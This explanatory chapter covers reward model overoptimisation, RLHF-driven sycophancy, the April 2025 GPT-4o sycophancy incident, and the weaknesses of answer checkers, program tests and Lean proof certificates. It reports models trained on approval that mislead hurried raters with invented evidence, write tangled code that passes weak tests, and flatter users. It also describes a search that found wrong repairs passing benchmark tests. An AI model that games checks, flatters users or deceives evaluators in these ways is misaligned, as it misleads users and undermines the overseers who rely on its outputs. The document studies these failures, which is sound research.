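Dorner and colleagues prove that, without a check, best-of-N accuracy never falls as N grows if, among answers to the same question, a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. In the three-group example, that chance goes from 0% to 100% and back to 0% as the score rises, so the condition fails for the highest-scoring answers.

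Best-of-2 is safe with a much less accurate scorer, where safe means only that selection doesn't reduce accuracy. Its gain over a single answer is $p(1-p)(2A-1)$, which is positive whenever the scorer's pairwise accuracy on that question is above 50% and the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If 5% of answers are right and pairwise accuracy is 91%, best-of-2 picks a right answer about 9% of the time.

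## What happens when a model is trained on approval

Best-of-N can return a persuasive wrong answer only if the model happens to write one, but training on the same scores changes what the model writes. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the next update starts from the changed model, so a kind of answer that was once rare can become the usual one.

If the policy exploits the preference model's errors in predicting raters' judgments, developers can find out by asking people to rate the new answers. This works badly when the policy exploits the raters' own errors, because the people checking are likely to make the same errors.

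### How approval rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can exploit a preference model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth about what raters like. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller preference models on 90,000 of the comparisons, then optimised against those models by best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

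At first the gold score rose together with the small model's score. Past a certain point, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. The gain in gold score followed these two formulas, with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

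The constant $a$ sets how fast the gold score improves at the start, and $b$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1.0 when $N$ is about 150, then falls to 0.95 at 1,000 and 0.66 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted their results up to 60,000.

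Simple random error in the preference model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. If an answer scores two points above average, its gold score is, on average, one point above average, and noise accounts for the other point. A higher score therefore still indicates a better answer. For the gold score to fall, the preference model has to be systematically wrong about the answers that optimisation reaches. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that the policy leaves the range of answers the preference model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the preference model learns to reward length, and it keeps doing so when answers have become far too long.

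The KL penalty, which RLHF usually uses to keep a policy close to its starting point, made policies stop moving sooner. However, a policy trained with it had no better gold score than an unpenalised policy that had moved the same distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Larger preference models and more comparisons did help, although preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

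Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that learn from preference pairs without training a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. When GPT-4 judged quality, Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall in quality. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

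*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tests how much a larger set of comparisons helps, using preference models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The highest gold score that best-of-N could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 1.41. For the smallest preference model, $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, but growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly.

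Their theory also gives a ceiling. If $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1\%$, the second term is about 8.7. A policy that moves further than that can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting errors. Aouad and colleagues tested this by selecting and reweighting existing answers, without human raters or policy training, so the figure is only a guide to how a budget should grow with the data.

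All the gold scores in these experiments come from preference models, so the curve peaks where approval is highest and falls as approval drops. A developer can't tell from the curve where the share of right answers is highest. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, such as raters choosing an answer that only appears to do the job.

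### Training a model to convince hurried raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure that mismatch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using real people and questions with known answers. A later review reports major bugs in their code, so the numbers below are disputed.

Training a model on approval involves three rewards. The true reward, $R^*$, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, depends on whether a person with limited time judges the answer correct. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic imitation of human judgement, used because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much. The worry is that a policy trained on $R^{\text{train}}$ also learns to raise $R^{\text{human}}$ while $R^*$ stays the same.

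One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The other came from APPS, a collection of hard programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Both starting models had about seven billion parameters.

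For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a preference model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model trained to imitate the judgements people made, without a time limit, of answers and arguments on the same task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study found that people checked a program by writing 2.4 simple tests on average, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgements. But two tests of whether code works are a weak correctness verifier rather than a preference model, so only the question-answering runs directly test training on a model of approval.

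The team then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge programs. The first group had three minutes per question and could read the passage. The second had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. For each task, they judged answers to 250 items from before and after training, without knowing which model had written each answer.

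| | Questions, Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs, two-test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. The last row covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares results on the same items.

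The first two rows also indicate that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. Evaluators err by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, so if the number of right answers stays the same, the increase in approved wrong answers is half the sum of the increases in approval and in errors. By this estimate, out of every 100 answers, evaluators approved about 8 more wrong ones with the Arena reward, 11 more with the task-specific reward and 14 more for programs. The number of right answers they approved rose by one, fell by five and stayed the same, respectively.

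A person's approval therefore became weaker evidence that an answer was right. Like passing any other check, approval multiplies the odds of this by at most $1/f$, where $f$ is the share of wrong answers that people approve. With the Arena reward, this limit fell from 2.1 to 1.4.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the errors. Wen and colleagues removed evaluators who agreed blindly during practice. The rest used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. Individually, 76% of evaluators got worse with the Arena reward, 71% with the task-specific reward and 90% on programs.

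The original model often undermined its own wrong answers by arguing for one option and then the other, or by citing irrelevant evidence. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on their own few tests. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to spot.

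### The true-reward run and the dispute over the code

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with $R^*$ as the training reward, using 160 of the 250 items. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. Wrong answers gained much less approval than they had under the imitation rewards.

This comparison is the best evidence that the reward is to blame, rather than reinforcement learning in general. Like R1-Zero's mixed languages, it also shows what a correctness reward can leave out. The question-answering model was rewarded for choosing the right option but not for explaining it well. Its explanations were mostly unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On programs, where evaluators didn't need an explanation, they became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better.

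In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may account for a large part of its findings. They argue that the bugs made the training set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

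The true-reward run shows that the training procedure could learn from a good reward, but it doesn't rule out a fault in how the code computed or supplied $R^{\text{train}}$, which could have left that run unaffected. A single corrected experiment also doesn't show that the effect is absent everywhere. Until someone repeats the whole study with working code, the percentages shouldn't serve as estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna and colleagues question whether this experiment shows models learning to mislead people, but they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to do so.

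Even if the numbers are right, they apply to small models judged by people in a hurry. Better evaluators, or the same ones with more time, might have caught more errors, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary evaluator skill or time.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that, in a different set of tests, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). An unverified claim may be correct, so these counts don't measure how many answers were wrong.

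### When training increases agreement with a false belief

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a preference model will increase a policy's sycophancy and when it will reduce it. Their result doesn't depend on Wen's experiment.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The RLHF objective given earlier, reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, has a known best solution:

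$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{w(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}, \qquad w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times a weight that grows with its score, divided by the average weight so that the new probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the old probabilities, so the weights differ more.

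The share of agreeing answers before training is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A]$. After training it is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A\,w]/\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A]\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(A, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

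The numerator is the covariance between agreement and weight among the original model's answers. The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have higher weights on average than corrections, which makes the covariance positive, and falls if the covariance is negative.

Suppose the original model agrees with the user 40% of the time, $\beta$ is 1, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Training then weights agreeing answers by $e \approx 2.72$ and corrections by 1, so the share of agreeing answers rises to $1.09/(1.09 + 0.6)$, or 64%. If corrections score one point more instead, the share falls to 20%. A model that initially agrees 1% of the time reaches only 2.7% under the first reward, because this training reweights answers that the model already gives.

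When $\beta$ is large, $w$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the covariance has the same sign as the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. A team can measure it before training by scoring a few dozen answers of each kind.

When $\beta$ is small, a few extreme scores can make the prediction wrong. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 4. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.2. If the model starts by agreeing 40% of the time, training with $\beta = 2$ raises that to 45%, but training with $\beta = 1$ lowers it to 33%, because it gives much more weight to the rare excellent corrections. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flatteries can make agreement more common even when corrections have the higher average. Best-of-N also puts most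 of the weight on the top scores when $N$ is large, because it changes the share of agreeing answers by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(A, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question.

### From the raters' choices to the reward gap

The reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections comes from the raters' choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction. If the raters' choices fit the model and there are enough of them, this average equals the mean reward gap. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favour of agreement.

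An audit of preference labels has to record how lopsided the choices are as well as which side usually wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all the comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09$, so the reward slightly favours correction.

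Including users from both sides of an argument doesn't by itself remove the bias towards agreement, because raters who reward agreement with the user will teach the model to agree with whichever side the user is on. Sharma and colleagues found a modest preference for answers that match the user's beliefs in Anthropic's comparisons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that shares it.

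### How often the reward favours agreement

An experiment tested how common the gap is by adding pressure from the user to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored all the answers.

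Agreeing answers had a higher average score than truthful corrections on 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The share was similar for all three preference models, the largest of which had about seven billion parameters.

Shapira and colleagues then divided the prompts by which kind of answer received the higher reward, and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As $N$ grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement received the higher reward, and more truthful on the others. A team that reports only the average over all prompts could see little change, or even an improvement, while the model gets steadily worse for a third of the users who are mistaken.

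The formula for best-of-N is exact, so the answers had to shift in the direction the scores favored. The experiment also showed that a score gap measured on answers one model was instructed to give predicts how another model's ordinary answers shift. Across the full set of prompts, a version of that second model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the model it started from. This fits the theory, though comparing two released models can't isolate the cause.

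The figure of 30% to 40% is less certain than the formula. The two instructions may have produced answers that differ in style as well as content, and an encouraging tone could account for part of the agreeing answers' scores. Some prompts contain no false belief, such as one where the user suggests that the answer to "What is your favorite color?" is blue. The reward models are also small compared with those that companies use. The preference models that have closed much of the gap on correctness benchmarks might do better here, but that can't be assumed without measuring it.

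In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) attribute sycophancy more to the policy. They theorize that it persists because the policy's internal representation of its feedback can't distinguish approval from accuracy, so better rewards might not be enough to remove it. Shapira's results don't rule this out, but they show that the direction of the reward matters.

### A penalty on agreement

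If the reward favours agreement, a developer can subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(y) \quad \text{on prompts with a false belief}, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $w$ of agreeing answers and corrections, respectively. In the example where agreement scores one point more and $\beta$ is 1, $\lambda$ is one point. The trained model then agrees 40% of the time, as it did before training. Of all the policies that meet this condition, it is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy, so it keeps as much as possible of what that policy learned from the preference model.

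The penalty keeps sycophancy from growing but doesn't reduce it below the starting level. On prompts where $\lambda$ is zero, training already leaves agreement no higher than before, so the penalty changes nothing. Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would be impractical, so a developer would use a single value for all prompts with a false belief. This keeps sycophancy from rising on average, but it can still rise on some prompts.

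The formula's harder requirement is that someone can tell which users are mistaken. Otherwise, the penalty also falls on answers that agree with users who are right, and teaches the model to contradict them. For a factual question, deciding that the user is mistaken takes the same information as checking whether an answer is correct. A developer who has that information for every training prompt could reward right answers directly, and would need the penalty mainly to preserve other things the preference model measures, such as clarity.

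The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which could be a language model or a small classifier trained for the job. Agreement can be hard to detect because users often imply their beliefs through how they frame a question, and an answer can endorse a belief by leaving out the objection to it. A policy trained to please users and avoid the detector may learn to give such answers. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but they haven't tested their own penalty in training.

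### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how training on users' approval went wrong in ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May.

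The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked useful when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs data can favour more agreeable answers. The company also had evidence that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

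An invented example shows how adding weight to a useful signal can shift training towards agreement. Suppose the main signal scores corrections one point higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement two points higher than corrections. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined reward favours corrections by 0.4 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, it favours agreement by 0.2 points, even though neither signal has changed. The thumbs data also came from people rating answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the strongest bias.

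OpenAI gives no measurements of how much each change contributed, and its explanation is cautious. Its account of the testing is firmer because it describes the company's own decisions. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the test partly measured the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to get. It couldn't have shown whether users were approving of worse advice.

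Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it, although researchers there had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' impressions because the numbers were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

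By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems, including hallucination and deception, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider an opt-in trial phase before some releases, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It kept users' feedback as a training signal but planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Ratings given weeks later are more informative about advice that can visibly fail, because users have had time to find out that it was wrong. If they never discover the mistake,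 their later ratings will be as favourable as their first.

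## Checking answers in mathematics and code by rule, test or proof

An automatic correctness check, unlike a user's rating, doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. But passing one means less than people often assume. An answer checker ignores the reasoning, tests cover only the inputs someone chose, and a proof checker confirms a formal statement that may differ from the intended one.

### Matching a final answer

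An answer checker first finds the final answer in the model's text. Developers usually instruct the model to put this answer in a box so the checker can skip everything else. The checker then normalises the answer, for instance by removing spaces and dollar signs, and compares it with the reference answer, first as text and then for mathematical equivalence.

Suppose the model answers 1/2 and the reference answer is 0.5. A text comparison rejects the answer, even if it ignores spaces. A checker that reads both as numbers can subtract one from the other, get zero and accept the answer.

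| Model's answer | Reference answer | Same text? | Same text after normalising? | Same value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/2$ with a stray space | 1/2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | No | No | Yes |
| 12/36 | 1/3 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.333 | 1/3 | No | No | Depends on the tolerance |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | No | No | Only if the checker converts units |

The checker released with *HARP* (2024), a mathematics benchmark, shows how much detail checking answers involves. It reads expressions with SymPy, a software library for algebra. SymPy's parser fails on commas, so the checker splits answers such as coordinates and compares the parts. Some comparisons would never finish, so it stops them after ten seconds.

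*Reliability of Checking an Answer Given by a Mathematical Expression* (2016) points out that no set of rules can recognise every pair of equal expressions, and proposes also comparing the values of the two expressions at a number of points. The chance of error can then be as small as the chance that two shuffles of a 36-card deck give the same order. The choice of points matters, since $x$ and $x^2$ are equal at 0 and 1 but nowhere else.

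### Right answers that the rules reject

Rule checkers often reject correct answers but seldom accept wrong ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. *Checking the Checkers* reports that their rule checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

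Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined answers that a rule checker had rejected. They took problems from a collection of more than 250,000, had a language model answer each one four times, and marked the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule checker. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models re-marked these, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be right. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and found only one wrong. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

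The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, not a false negative rate, so it doesn't conflict with the 10.4%. Suppose a checker rejects 10.4% of right answers and every wrong one. If a model gets 858 of 1,000 answers right, the checker rejects 89 right answers and 142 wrong ones, so 39% of its rejections are mistakes. If the model gets only 300 right, the checker rejects 31 right answers and 700 wrong ones, so 4% of its rejections are mistakes. A rejection is weaker evidence of error when the model is more accurate.

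A rule checker's false negative rate can also rise when it checks stronger models. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that when three popular rule checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of right answers. They accepted a smaller share of right answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

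Much of the error comes from how developers set up the checker. *Checking the Checkers* reports that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the rewrites. The audit also found a rare false positive, in a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of 0.01% would have this effect, which is harmless for a measured length but not for a count of arrangements. A team should therefore test the exact configuration it plans to use, both on pairs of equal answers and on pairs that differ slightly. *HARP* includes such test cases.

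If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects the right answer and accepts any answer that repeats the error. Comparing answers with the reference more carefully doesn't help. *Checking the Checkers* reports wrong references for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks described earlier, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions about databases. When several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the reference, it is worth reworking the problem by hand.

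### Running a program on chosen inputs

A checker tests a program by running the code from the model's answer in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. The checker supplies inputs, compares each output with the expected one, and accepts the program if all of them match within a time limit. Passing shows that the program gave the expected outputs on those inputs, but not that it would handle other inputs correctly or that a project's maintainers would accept the code.

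Suppose a program is wrong on a share $b$ of all possible inputs, and a tester draws $T$ inputs at random. The chance that every test misses the fault is

$$(1-b)^T$$

If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, it passes ten random tests 90% of the time and 800 random tests 0.03% of the time. Well-chosen tests need far fewer inputs. A program that fails only on an empty list might pass thousands of random tests, but a single test with an empty list would catch the error.

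*Checking the Checkers* reports that when researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' success rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the models had. The programs were the same, so the original tests had passed many faulty ones.

Fuller tests can also be wrong. On MBPP, the other set of short tasks that Stroebl and colleagues used, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that fuller tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. A test can reject a correct program because it checks for something the task didn't specify, such as a particular order for a list of results.

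Larger programs leave more room for faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs from open-source projects, and a model's repair succeeds if the project's tests pass. *Checking the Checkers* describes an attack that kept revising a repair known to be incorrect until it passed. The attack worked on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, compared with 18.4% for a single attempt. These figures measure how often a deliberate search finds an incorrect repair that passes, not how often a repair written to fix the bug is wrong. They matter most for training, because training is also a search for whatever passes the tests.

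Asking a language model to write the missing tests can create the opposite problem, where tests reject correct code. In the same audit, such tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the correct repair. Before using new tests, a team should run them on a solution it knows to be right and on several it knows to be wrong.

### Checking every step of a proof

A formal proof spells out an argument in enough detail for a computer to check each step against the rules of logic. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, is the most popular tool for this among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean's library, mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

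The author first states the theorem in Lean, along with definitions of any objects mathlib lacks. A person or an AI system then writes the proof, often with commands that fill in routine steps. Lean expands these into a complete argument and passes it to the kernel, the small core program that checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the files.

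Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody can read a proof that long, so trust in it depends on the checking.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out four levels of checking:

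| Check | What it adds | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two blue ticks beside the theorem in the editor | Finds gaps in this proof | The imported files, the axioms and the meaning of the statement |
| A list of the axioms used | Finds gaps in earlier results that the proof relies on, and any added assumptions | The honesty of the imported files, and the meaning of the statement |
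| Re-checking the stored proof with the program lean4checker | Catches code that bypassed the kernel | That nobody tampered more cunningly, and the meaning of the statement |
| The program Comparator, with a second, independent checker | Guards against deliberately deceptive proofs and a bug in one checker | Lean's logic, the sandbox, Comparator itself and the meaning of the statement |

The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, so the blue ticks alone aren't enough for them. The second checker is also useful in practice because Lean's kernel had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a proof of something false. But at every level, the last column includes the meaning of the statement, which re-checking the proof can't settle.

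### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI released on 24 November 2026, shows how a proof checker and its human readers divide the work. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are solid shapes with flat sides, called facets, in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. A cube has three dimensions, six facets and a diameter of three.

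Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, gives the conjecture as the claim that some polynomial in the number of dimensions $d$ and the number of facets $n$ is always at least as large as the diameter. In 2010 Kalai ran an online collaboration that tried to settle it either way. To disprove it, one must show that every polynomial $f$ fails for some polytope $P$:

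$$\forall f\ \exists P:\quad \mathrm{diameter}(P) > f(n,d)$$

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted a result that OpenAI's model had proved, relying on its Lean certificate rather than reading the proof. That is a reasonable use of a certificate, since Lean's kernel checks logical steps more reliably than a human reader does.

A person still had to confirm that the formal statement was the right one. If it had begun with "there exists" instead of "for all", it would have claimed only that some polynomial fails for some polytope, which the constant polynomial 2 and an ordinary cube prove. If it had used only the bound $n-d$, its proof would have repeated Francisco Santos's 2010 disproof of the original Hirsch conjecture. Lean would accept a valid proof of either version. The reader therefore has to check the quantifiers and the definitions of polytope,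 facet and diameter, but doesn't have to follow the construction.

The certificate doesn't measure how much the result matters in practice either. The simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, is usually described as a walk from corner to corner, so the disproof means this idealised version can't always finish in polynomial time. Huiberts thinks the result has limited practical relevance, because real implementations don't follow the idealised version and the smallest polytope in the construction has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions.

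### When the formal statement is the wrong one

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. It formalises Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$. This claim is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. It therefore has no proof, and anyone who tried to prove it would soon notice the mistake.

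Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose a theorem begins "for every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3". No such number exists, so anything the theorem claims about it is vacuously true, and Lean will accept a proof. A theorem's name can also mislead. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can name a statement after the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers, when the statement is about something else.

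OpenAI's large release of mathematics papers in October 2026 shows how often a Lean certificate can cover less than readers assume. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems with results, of which 42% had complete Lean certificates, and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena later reported that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary, so the certificate is sound but provides no evidence for the main theorem.

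Reading the statement can be a large job. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that it has a proof, because the theorem would be false if its list omitted a group. But a proof doesn't rule out errors that make the theorem weaker.

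Benchmarks can also contain faulty formal statements. *Checking the Checkers* reports an audit of five sets of Lean problems that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by machine. Some problems had vacuous statements, which inflate scores, and others had statements that could not be proved, which lower scores. In a separate experiment, a system translated models' answers into Lean and then tried to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers that passed were right. Lean had checked the proofs, so the wrong answers probably passed because of translation errors.

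Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, describes a registry that runs two separate checks on each entry. An entry has a short formal statement, a proof of any length and a description in ordinary language. The tool Comparator checks mechanically that the proof establishes exactly the formal statement. A language model then judges whether the statement appears to match the description. This judgement can be wrong, and Tao stresses that the two checks together fall well short of human peer review.

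### From verdicts to training

RLVR can use any of these checks as its reward. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers and the checker gives each one a 1 or a 0. Training then makes an answer more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the rest of the group. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1, the adjustment for answer $i$ is proportional to

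$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two that passed get $+1.73$ each and the other six get $-0.58$ each. If the checker wrongly rejected a correct answer, that answer is among the six, and training makes it less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every adjustment is zero and the question does not help train the policy.

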